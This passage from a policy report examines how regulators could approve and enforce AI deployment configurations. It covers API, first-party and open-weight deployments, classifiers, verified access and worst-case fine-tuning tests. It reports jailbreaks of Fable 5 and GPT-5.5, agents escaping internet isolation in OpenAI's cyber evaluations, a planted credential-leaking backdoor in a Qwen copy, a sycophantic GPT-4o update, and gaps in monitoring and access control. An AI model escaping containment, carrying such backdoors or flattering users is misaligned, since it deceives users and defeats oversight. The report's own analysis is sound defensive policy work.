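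Anthropic then changed the safeguards again. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. A less capable model answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, introduced on August 7, cut the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

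### What configuration approval would have required

At launch, a regulator would have issued two certificates with the same weights hash but different entries for safeguards and users. It could have tested dangerous capabilities once, on Mythos 5, because anything Fable 5 could do with its safeguards bypassed would come from the same weights. For the rest of Fable 5's review, the regulator would have assessed how hard those safeguards were to bypass.

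The June 12 order would have needed grounds for suspension that were written in advance. If Fable 5 had been certified on the condition that nobody could get around its classifiers, Amazon's finding would clearly have shown a breach. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If so, no product would keep such a certificate for long. A more useful condition would be that users can't obtain a dangerous capability that public models lack. The two sides might still have disagreed about whether Fable 5 met that condition, but they could have settled this by giving Fable 5 and other models the same tasks.

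Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A regulator could adapt the scale so that a certificate lapses when a jailbreak scores above a certain level. But the first score falls as public models improve, so the same jailbreak would look less serious a year later, even though an attack that used it could do just as much damage.

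The suspension would also have applied only to Fable 5, unless the regulator had a separate reason to act against Mythos 5, whose approval never depended on Fable 5's safeguards. Any condition on users' nationality would belong in the certificate's entry for users. A regulator should include such a condition only if the developer can check it, since Anthropic could obey this one only by shutting off every customer.

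When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, the regulator would have had to revise the list of permitted users and perhaps examine how those organizations controlled their accounts, but it wouldn't have needed to retest the weights. Reuters quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as objecting to "the government picking the customers". A certificate could partly address that objection by stating criteria that any organization may satisfy.

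The FDA's approach to safeguards would have required approval for the new classifier of July 1. A clause like Larch Bank's, which allows later versions that pass set tests, would have worked only after the regulator added Amazon's technique and variations on it to those tests. The developer would also have had to rerun the existing tests, since retraining a classifier to catch one technique can make it miss another.

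Blocking 99% of attempts isn't enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which makes repeated attempts easier to notice. If a regulator accepts the classifier partly because of that monitoring, the certificate has to require both the classifier and the monitoring.

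The biology update is harder to classify because Anthropic loosened a safeguard to make the product more useful. If Fable 5's certificate had described the safeguard as blocking nearly all biology questions, the update would have needed a new approval, like the wider travel limit on the FDA's surgical robot. But the certificate could instead have set a minimum share of dangerous requests that the classifier must catch. If the classifier still met that minimum, the update would not have needed a new approval, like the planned retraining of the FDA's hospital alarm.

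Setting a minimum seems better, because a developer could then stop blocking harmless questions without a new application each time. A regulator would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifier caught before and after the change, measured on test requests that Anthropic hadn't used in training. Anthropic hasn't published those figures. It reports that fallbacks fell by 85%, and that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

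The promises Anthropic made in June probably didn't oblige it to show the government this change first. It promised to give officials early access to major new models with their safeguards, and to share safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks or misuse. The August update improved an existing product and wasn't a response to jailbreaks or misuse. A configuration approval would cover any change to the classifier, including one made for customers' convenience.

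Fable 5's certificate would also have to name the fallback model that answers blocked requests. At the end of June, requests blocked by the new classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August blocked requests went to Opus 5. Because the fallback model answers the requests that the classifier flags as risky, replacing it should count as a change to a safeguard.

### What users add

Even in its own product, a developer doesn't supply everything the model reads. Connectors fetch data from other services. The builder of a custom version of ChatGPT can use actions to link it to outside software, and OpenAI's documentation describes using them to search company databases and services such as Salesforce. Users can also write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and some products save memories from earlier ones. The model reads all of this along with the approved system prompt,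 so two people using the same certified product may have quite different configurations. One might ask it cooking questions, while the other has connected a work email account and told the assistant never to ask before acting.

The developer can still set firm limits, because these additions pass through its servers. It can offer connectors only from an approved list, make them read-only unless the user confirms an action, cap the length of instructions and memories, and prevent anything a user writes from switching off a classifier. The log can record which connectors were active and a hash of the custom text. An investigator could use the hash to tell that the text had changed, but not to read it, which protects privacy but makes an incident harder to explain. Testers should try the product with both typical and deliberately hostile additions. Testers can't do much about a connector whose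 owner changes it after approval, as Chen and colleagues saw with published tools.

Some first-party products run partly on the user's computer. Claude Code's scaffold does, so Anthropic's servers have to rely on the program to report its own version. A user who alters the scaffold, or connects it to dozens of outside tools, is in nearly the same position as an API customer who writes one from scratch.

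### When the developer is mistaken

All these controls depend on the developer knowing what it is running. Several disclosures in 2026 showed that developers don't always know this about their test environments. In July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* attributes a September incident to an error in the settings. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have also made disclosures. In cases like these, staff believed an environment was closed when agents could get out of it.

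The same mistake could enter a certificate without anyone lying. If the developer copied "no internet access" from its design documents, an auditor would find that the documents, certificate and log all agreed. The hashes would match too, provided the reviewers had approved the faulty settings file.

A misconfigured test also gives results for a configuration that nobody meant to test. A model with unintended internet access may do things it could never do in the product, while a model whose tools failed to load may look safer than it is. Correct settings wouldn't remove every difference between a test and the product. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a study of gaps between agents' behavior in safety evaluations and in production.

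A developer can catch some of these errors by testing the running system. Before each evaluation, and at random times in the product, an automated check can try to contact a prohibited host, use a forbidden permission and send the classifier a request it should block. People who didn't build the environment should write these checks, because its builders may miss the same route again. The checks will still miss any route that nobody thought of, so simple restrictions are safer than elaborate ones. According to The Insider, OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet when it resumed training on October 1. Disconnection is easier to verify than a filter that lets some traffic through.

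## Enforcing an approval on an API, where customers write the scaffold

API customers run their scaffolds on machines that the provider never sees. But the provider runs the model and receives every request, so it can check part of the configuration each time. Larch Bank hosts its coding agent's model itself, but if it called the same model over an API, the provider could check only some of the certificate's fields.

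| Field | What the provider can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and effort | Both, because it runs the model | Nothing important |
| System prompt | The full text, which it can hash | Rules that Larch's code follows without telling the model |
| Tools | Definitions, the model's calls, and the results Larch sends back | What a tool does when it runs, and whether the reported result is true |
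| Scaffold | Patterns in the order and timing of requests | The code |
| Token budget | Tokens per request and per account | Which requests belong to the same task, unless Larch labels them |
| Safeguards | Its own classifiers | Any that Larch runs |
| Permissions | What the model tries to do | What Larch's credentials allow, and whether a person approved a merge |
| Users | The account, and each end user if Larch sends an identifier | Who is at the keyboard |
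| Other models | None | Work that Larch gives to another company's model |

The gap matters most for tools. The model writes a call such as "run tests", and the customer's software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. If Larch changed the code behind "run tests" so that it also deployed the program, the provider would receive the same tool definition and much the same results. The provider couldn't check for this by sending test inputs to the tool, as Chen and colleagues did, because it can't access the bank's network.

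The provider's records also have gaps. OpenAI normally keeps API prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days, and it exempts some approved customers through an arrangement called zero data retention. An inspector investigating a March incident in June may find no prompts. A certificate could require the provider to keep hashes of the system prompt and tool definitions for longer.

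### Controlling the tools

A provider could allow only the tools that it hosts. OpenAI's API already offers containers, which are isolated computing environments on the company's servers where a model can run code. The provider knows what such a tool does and can log each command. But a customer's program can treat any text the model writes as a command, so a ban on customers' own tools would make them less convenient to connect without preventing it. The ban would also exclude much of what businesses want from an API. Larch would have to copy its repositories to the provider's servers, and an agent that answers questions from a company's private database couldn't work unless the company moved the database there too.

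An allow-list is less drastic. The provider compares each tool definition in a request with a list of approved ones and rejects the request if any definition isn't on the list. This costs almost nothing to run and would stop honest mistakes, such as an engineer adding a web browser to an approved agent. It can't detect changes to the code behind a definition, and, as with hosted tools, the customer can get around it by sending commands as ordinary text. Developers also adjust tool descriptions often, because the model reads them, and each edit would need a new entry on the list. Customers with many tools of their own could wait weeks for small improvements.

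### Controlling the scaffold

If the provider also runs the scaffold, the API becomes much more like a first-party product. The provider can fix the code, cap the budget for a whole task and require confirmation before risky actions, using the same signatures and logs. It still can't control the customer's outer program, which might start a thousand hosted agents and combine their work. Remote tools also remain a problem because OpenAI's API can connect a model to MCP servers that other companies run.

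Customers would lose some privacy and choice if they had to use the provider's scaffold. OpenAI's API endpoint for agents, for example, stores the agents' working data until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention there. Performance may also suffer, because the provider's model may work better in a different scaffold.

Attestation would let customers keep the scaffold on their own machines. A security chip measures the program as it starts and signs the measurement. If the measurement matches the approved hash, the provider gives the program a short-lived key. This would establish which scaffold is running, at least on hardware the provider trusts, but not what the scaffold's tools do, and another program could still operate the approved one from outside. Customers would also need suitable hardware and a fixed build, which is manageable for a bank's servers but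 awkward for a developer who changes the code every day.

OpenAI already uses a narrow form of attestation in its program for cybersecurity users. Individual members must sign in with a physical security key, which sends signed information about its own model when the member registers it. This information helps OpenAI confirm that nobody can copy the sign-in secret to another device, but it doesn't cover the software the member then uses.

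### A restriction on outside scaffolds

Anthropic restricted other companies' scaffolds in April 2026, though apparently for commercial reasons. From April 4, subscribers to its Pro and Max plans had to pay separately to use outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw, instead of drawing on their monthly allowance (The Next Web, 2026). The allowance still covered Anthropic's own Claude Code and Cowork, according to the notice reposted as *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. One heavy user, writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, said the new cost of $25 to $50 a day was unacceptable. The same article attributes the change to limited capacity and the priority Anthropic gave its core products.

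Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that by mid-May Anthropic was bringing outside tools back to paid plans, with a separate monthly credit for using them.

This is weak evidence that a provider could enforce a safety rule about scaffolds. Anthropic only had to distinguish outside tools from its own well enough to bill for them, and anyone willing to pay could keep using them. It never had to decide whether OpenClaw was safe. The episode is better evidence that if a regulator approved only providers' own scaffolds, independent developers would lose customers to companies that also supply their models. To avoid this, the regulator would have to publish criteria that an outside scaffold can meet.

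### Verified customers

A provider can check who its customers are and give trusted ones more access, instead of inspecting their scaffolds. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify their identity before using its latest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to involve a government photo ID and proof that the developer belonged to the organization. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check covers the organization and not each user, so it wouldn't reveal which employee was misusing an account.

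OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, goes much further, with two tiers of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes some of the blocks around general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research. On OpenAI's own test of advanced cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0%. Removing those blocks made little difference on these requests because Sol itself refused nearly all of them. A certificate that recorded only the state of the classifiers would leave out most of the difference between the tiers.

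Access to the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, depends on a series of checks that come close to a configuration approval:

1. OpenAI approves the organization for Red, and separately for this model.
2. An owner of the organization's account switches on Red for a named project.
3. The customer sends requests with a key from that project, from an internet address on an approved list.
4. Each request names the exact model and asks for Red access.
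5. If the project has zero data retention, the customer must also set up a separate monitoring system.

Requiring customers to ask for access in each request is a useful precaution. With GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the program, a request that omits the access setting gets the standard safeguards even if the customer has Red approval, so an engineer who forgets it gets more protection.

None of these checks covers the scaffold. OpenAI advises customers to isolate their agents from production systems and the open internet, monitor their actions and define which targets they may touch, but only as best practices. One approved customer could therefore run the model in a sealed laboratory while another gives it full access to a live network. Identity checks make it easier to find the second customer after an accident, but they do little to prevent the accident. A regulator could improve the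 program considerably by requiring isolation for Red access and inspecting for compliance.

Verification also takes time and excludes some legitimate users. When OpenAI expanded access in April 2026, it started with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers and expected onboarding to be gradual, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI once found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision, so a public licensing scheme would need an appeal process for such errors.

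### Contracts and audits

A contract can cover things the provider can't observe. OpenAI's terms for trusted cyber access limit customers to approved defensive uses by their own staff. Customers must report material changes to the information in their applications and can't share or resell access without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers damage, the customer must pay OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

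The terms let OpenAI demand further documents, but they don't include an express right to inspect a customer's systems. Without inspections, a contract mostly helps after something has gone wrong. An auditor could read the scaffold's code, run its tools and check what the agent's credentials allow, which the provider can't do. But if a provider had 20,000 customers in high-risk fields and audited 200 a year, each would be audited once a century on average. Audits therefore make sense for a small group with unusual permissions. The threat of unlimited liability will deter a bank more than a criminal using a false name. It may also discourage a small, honest consultancy from signing up if it can't insure against that liability.

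### Classifiers that work with any scaffold

Safeguard classifiers don't depend on the customer's cooperation, because they run on the provider's servers and check what enters and leaves the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two stages for cybersecurity. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies which kind of threat, if any, the response poses, and blocks it when the risk is high. OpenAI can also review accounts that repeatedly cause concern, and then restrict or ban them.

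OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex on April 23, 2026, but released it in the API a day later because, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), "API deployments require different safeguards". OpenAI therefore treated the same weights as two deployments. The short delay suggests it had nearly finished the extra safeguards, so the case doesn't show that the API needed a long separate review.

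The system card describes some of the differences. A company that serves many people through one API account can send an identifier for each person, so OpenAI can act against a single abuser without cutting off everyone else. With customers who do a lot of security work, OpenAI also arranges to preserve flagged content or share information about threats. But API customers can change the policy on when a model operating a computer must ask a person to confirm an action, so a regulator who approved GPT-5.5 for ChatGPT couldn't assume that the same confirmations would appear in a customer's product.

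Classifiers can fail. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks found in its other external tests. Even so, a regulator approving configurations would have to delay the certificate until AISI had tested the version that customers would use.

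A classifier that judges each request alone will also miss harm that becomes visible only over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same point to explain the company's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5. The rule affected business customers who previously had zero data retention, including those who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept.

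Both companies have since looked for a compromise. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts, The Stack reports. In the meantime, Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention with the Fable models for internal business applications. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing checks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. The customer sees the full alert and can choose whether to share the content.

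These designs protect confidential data, but they weaken investigations. If OpenAI receives a serious alert and the customer declines to explain it, OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to find out whether the alert was false. They have to either suspend a customer who may be innocent or keep serving one who may be dangerous. To avoid this, a certificate could require customers with reduced safeguards to agree in advance to show flagged content to an independent assessor.

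Strict classifiers also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic said that a request went to the fallback model in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The share could be far higher at a security company, because Fable 5's classifiers block routine penetration testing along with real attacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

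### Finding a forbidden configuration among a million accounts

Suppose a regulator forbids a certain configuration, such as an agent with hacking tools and no human approval, and asks a provider to find the customers who run it. The provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them break the rule. Its detector looks at prompts, tool definitions and traffic. It catches 95% of the forbidden configurations and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts:

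0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct flags

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false flags

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

So only about 9% of the flags are right, even though the detector sounds accurate. A provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off more than ten innocent customers for each guilty one. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

Running the detector repeatedly would flag more innocent accounts. If it ran every month and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 113,500 of them at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag many of the same accounts each time, such as those of security companies and universities, whose work resembles the activity it is designed to detect.

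Human review is affordable for a large company. At half an hour per account, one round of 10,940 flags would take 5,470 hours, or about a year's work for three people. But reviewers who read the same prompts as the detector will often make the same mistakes. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 900 forbidden and 100 innocent accounts would remain, and 90% of the remaining flags would be right. To get close to that, the provider needs evidence the detector didn't have, such as the code behind a tool or a record of who approved the agent's actions, and it would usually have to ask the customer for these.

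The provider can also search a smaller group. Suppose 10,000 accounts have asked for reduced safeguards, and 500 of them run the forbidden configuration. The same detector would produce 475 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct. This is a good reason to combine verified access with monitoring, though it doesn't help with offenders who never ask for reduced safeguards. All these figures also assume that the detector keeps catching 95% of offenders, and that rate would probably fall over time as customers who want to avoid detection learn to look ordinary.

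### Who should hold the approval

If the provider holds the approval, one certificate can cover the model, the classifiers, the hosted tools and the account checks for all its customers. A small developer can then start work the same day without applying for anything. But the provider becomes responsible for scaffolds it can't inspect, so it will probably ban whatever looks risky. Large customers can negotiate exceptions, while a two-person company may only get an automated refusal. The provider may also sell products that compete with its customers', so it shouldn't have the final say on which customer scaffolds are acceptable.

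If each deployer needs its own approval, the certificate can describe the whole system, because the deployer knows what its tools do, who uses them and which credentials the agent has. An inspector can also visit the deployer. But testing costs would fall hardest on small companies. At AISI's prices, each round of tests would cost about $3,000, so a developer who needed a new approval every month would spend about $36,000 a year on test runs alone. A bank could easily afford this, but many independent developers would have to give up or stop improving their products.

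Deployers would also need a new approval whenever the provider withdrew a model. For example, OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027. Every deployer with a certificate for that model would have to switch to another model and repeat its tests before that date, and the regulator would receive all the applications at about the same time. The provider would still have to help enforce approvals by refusing requests without a valid certificate number.

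It seems best to divide responsibility between the provider and deployers. The provider would hold a basic approval that lets customers use any scaffold with the standard safeguards. A deployer would need its own approval only if it wanted weaker safeguards or gave an agent the power to do serious harm, such as moving customers' money or controlling equipment. Daybreak already divides customers roughly this way for safeguards, although OpenAI makes the decisions. Dangerous permissions are harder to handle because the provider can't see them. An agent that moves money may send ordinary requests, so the regulator would have to rely on deployers to declare such uses, and on bank supervisors and similar bodies to find deployers who don't.

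Small developers would still struggle to get the second kind of approval, so they should be able to share one. OpenAI's current terms make this difficult, since a customer can use trusted cyber access only for its own staff unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Security vendors and consultancies can apply to a separate partner program, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. A regulator could go further and let the maker of a scaffold get a fixed version approved, much as Tidepool did with Loop, and let any small company use it unchanged. The maker would pay for the tests once and spread the cost across its users, but a company that altered the scaffold would need its own approval.

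## Enforcing an approval once the weights are public

Suppose Mason-2, the invented model in Larch Bank's specimen certificate, has open weights, meaning that its developer has published them for anyone to download, run and alter. The certificate would still bind Larch, because an inspector can visit the bank and compare its servers with the record. But anyone else who has downloaded Mason-2 can run it on their own machine with any prompt, any tools and no misuse classifier.

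### What publication ends

A developer that publishes weights gives up most of the controls it has over its own product or API. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, so it can't suspend an abuser or notice that someone has connected hacking tools. It can publish a system prompt and a classifier alongside the weights, but users can leave them out, along with any token limits and approval steps.

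Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw that version. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model's roughly 120 billion parameters, stored at about four bits each, take up 60 gigabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary memory stick.

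Users can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of public text models are versions retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Every altered copy has a new hash, even one merely compressed to run on a smaller computer. An inspector with a list of forbidden hashes would therefore find only unaltered copies.

### Who can still enforce an approval

A developer can require a configuration in its license, for instance by allowing use only with a named classifier. The research institute Epoch AI marks some open models in its database as restricted in use, including Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Thinking, and others as unrestricted, including Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b. A bank's lawyers will make sure it follows the license terms, but a criminal will ignore them, and the developer then has to discover the breach, find the person responsible and sue, possibly in another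 country.

Hosting companies can do more. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous open models could work, because users have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. How much a host can control depends on its business. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that offer open models to customers. These companies are in the same position as API providers, so a regulator could require them to attach an approved classifier, verify customers and refuse requests without a certificate number. The rule would have to cover all such hosts, since customers can easily move to a cheaper or less strict one. A cloud company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know which scaffold a customer runs on them.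 A download site can remove a file or ask users to identify themselves, but it can't control what they do with their copies.

Rules for hosts also don't reach people who have enough hardware to run a model themselves. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models need specialized hardware while others run on a personal device. The rules would therefore work best for the largest models, which are probably the most dangerous, but small models are improving too. Identity checks on every download would cover small models, but an article in Just Security warns that such checks would destroy the core of open access.

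National rules have another gap, because most of the capable open models are Chinese and hosts abroad can serve them. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has considered making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would regulate a model's origin rather than its configuration. Larch couldn't rent a Chinese model even with every safeguard in place, but a user could still run an American model without safeguards.

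Regulators can much more easily reach businesses that deploy open models. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that these businesses may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The guidance recommends first checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, then testing how the model behaves. In a recent experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a hidden behavior in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the altered model handed over a project's credentials when its input contained a trigger. Ordinary tests would probably never include the trigger, but the copy's hash would differ from the original's.

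A matching hash wouldn't help if the developer itself had planted the behavior. Still, if banks and hospitals were legally required to verify the weights, run a classifier and limit the agent's permissions, a regulator could enforce nearly all of Larch's certificate against them, though not against a criminal group.

The last option is to make companies liable for selling forbidden scaffolds, much as the EPA pursues sellers of parts that defeat emission controls. A law could cover software whose main purpose is to break into networks without human approval. This might put some commercial sellers out of business. But many scaffolds are free, and attackers can also use general coding scaffolds. They may not need a seller, since Qian and colleagues showed that strong models can write effective scaffolds for weaker ones.

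Broad liability would also threaten one of the main benefits of open weights. As a Brookings article points out, anyone can develop and sell a scaffold for an open model, whereas the provider of a closed model will build only a limited number. The United States also faces a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends free-speech protections in any system for licensing them. Sellers of scaffolds, which are ordinary code, would surely ask for the same protections.

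### Safeguards trained into the model

Because users can detach a separate classifier, researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights. One method filters dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues find that this can work for a whole field of science. One team's filter for hazardous biology used less than 1% as much computing as training did, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering works less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity, and researchers don't yet know whether it can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones.

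*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut.

The other method is to train the model so that later retraining can't easily undo its safeguards. Casper and colleagues believe that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Researchers have struggled to compare methods because each team chose its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, using nine kinds of tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists how well such defenses work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

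Even a safeguard that is expensive to remove may not last long. If removal cost $1 million, very few people would pay, but one who did could publish the altered weights, and everyone else would get them for free. A regulator could reasonably count such a safeguard as a delay, but shouldn't approve a dangerous model because of it.

### Sealed weights

A more drastic proposal is to give users the weights only in encrypted form. A scheme of this kind would work roughly as follows.

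1. The developer encrypts the weights and distributes the file.
2. A user loads it on a machine whose processor can hide part of its memory even from the machine's owner.
3. The processor provides attestation for the software that will run the model, including the classifier and scaffold. If that software is the approved version, a key server sends the decryption key to the protected memory.
4. The user can now send requests but can't copy the weights or run them with other software. The key expires after a set time, so the regulator can withdraw the approval by stopping renewals.

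This would let a regulator enforce a configuration on someone else's premises almost as well as in a first-party product, although outside tools could still change unnoticed. The hardware would have to resist tampering by an owner who can work on it in private for months. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. Chipmakers may find better protections, but a single successful attacker could publish the decrypted weights.

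Sealed weights are also no longer open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes open-weight models as those whose parameters "anyone can download, run, and modify". People could download a sealed file, but they would need permission to run it and couldn't study or change what was inside. It would be a closed model running in the customer's building, which might suit a hospital that can't send records elsewhere. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises a similar possibility, that in high-stakes fields some weights could go only to verified users with approved uses. A regulator may want such an arrangement for the most dangerous models, but should call it restricted access.

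### Approval at the moment of release

None of these measures reliably stops a determined user, so a regulator has to make its main decision before the weights are published. The approval has to cover the strongest configuration that anyone could build from the weights, because users can replace everything in the configuration the developer intends to publish. The tester therefore needs to use worst-case elicitation, including fine-tuning the model for the harmful task.

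Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker, retraining the model with OpenAI's own best methods. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing, then trained one model on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles with a browser and a command line. They left out a third risk, AI that improves itself, because they judged the model to be far from a dangerous level.

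The team compared the fine-tuned model's results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level, to judge whether the fine-tuned model was dangerous in absolute terms. They also compared the results with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to help judge whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything they didn't already have.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A regulator can't rely on the published configuration, because a fine-tuned version can perform very differently. On a test of long written answers about biological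 threats, the model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

Training on hacking raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. More elaborate scaffolding and repeated sampling added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical in private but would probably attract attention on a live network.

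OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group used these findings to conclude that even strong fine-tuning didn't bring the model to the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests at least one other open model already scored at or near the same level. The company went ahead with the release.

This is a good design for a release test, but a regulator would need to strengthen it. OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic and their training data limited, so they may have underestimated what the model could do. Scaffolds have improved much since then, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, and anyone can use new scaffolds with the old weights. A regulator should therefore require a wider safety margin for an open release than for a closed one.

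Comparing a model only with others already available also lets risk build up gradually. If each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little. Wallace and colleagues recognize this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

Mistakes would also accumulate. Suppose 20 dangerous models come up for review over several years, and the regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

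1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With closed models, the regulator could correct a mistaken approval by suspending it. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through an API, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming.

### What developers did in 2026

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports no public indication of rigorous safety testing by the leading open-weight developers. Casper and colleagues found reports of such fine-tuning tests only for gpt-oss, though most of the models they surveyed date from 2025.

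Much of the public evidence on the leading open models of 2026 comes from government testers. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose safeguards barely hindered its work. The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which went further than GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block requests for help with offensive hacking. These tests help defenders prepare, but testing after publication can't influence whether the developer publishes.

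US policy has the same weakness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. Open models need early review more than closed ones do, because a regulator can still act against a closed model after release.

There is some support for changing this. *Responsibility follows control* quotes no developer who wants a ban, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

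### How long a restriction on a closed model can matter

If a regulator restricts a closed model, an attacker can wait for an equally capable open one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

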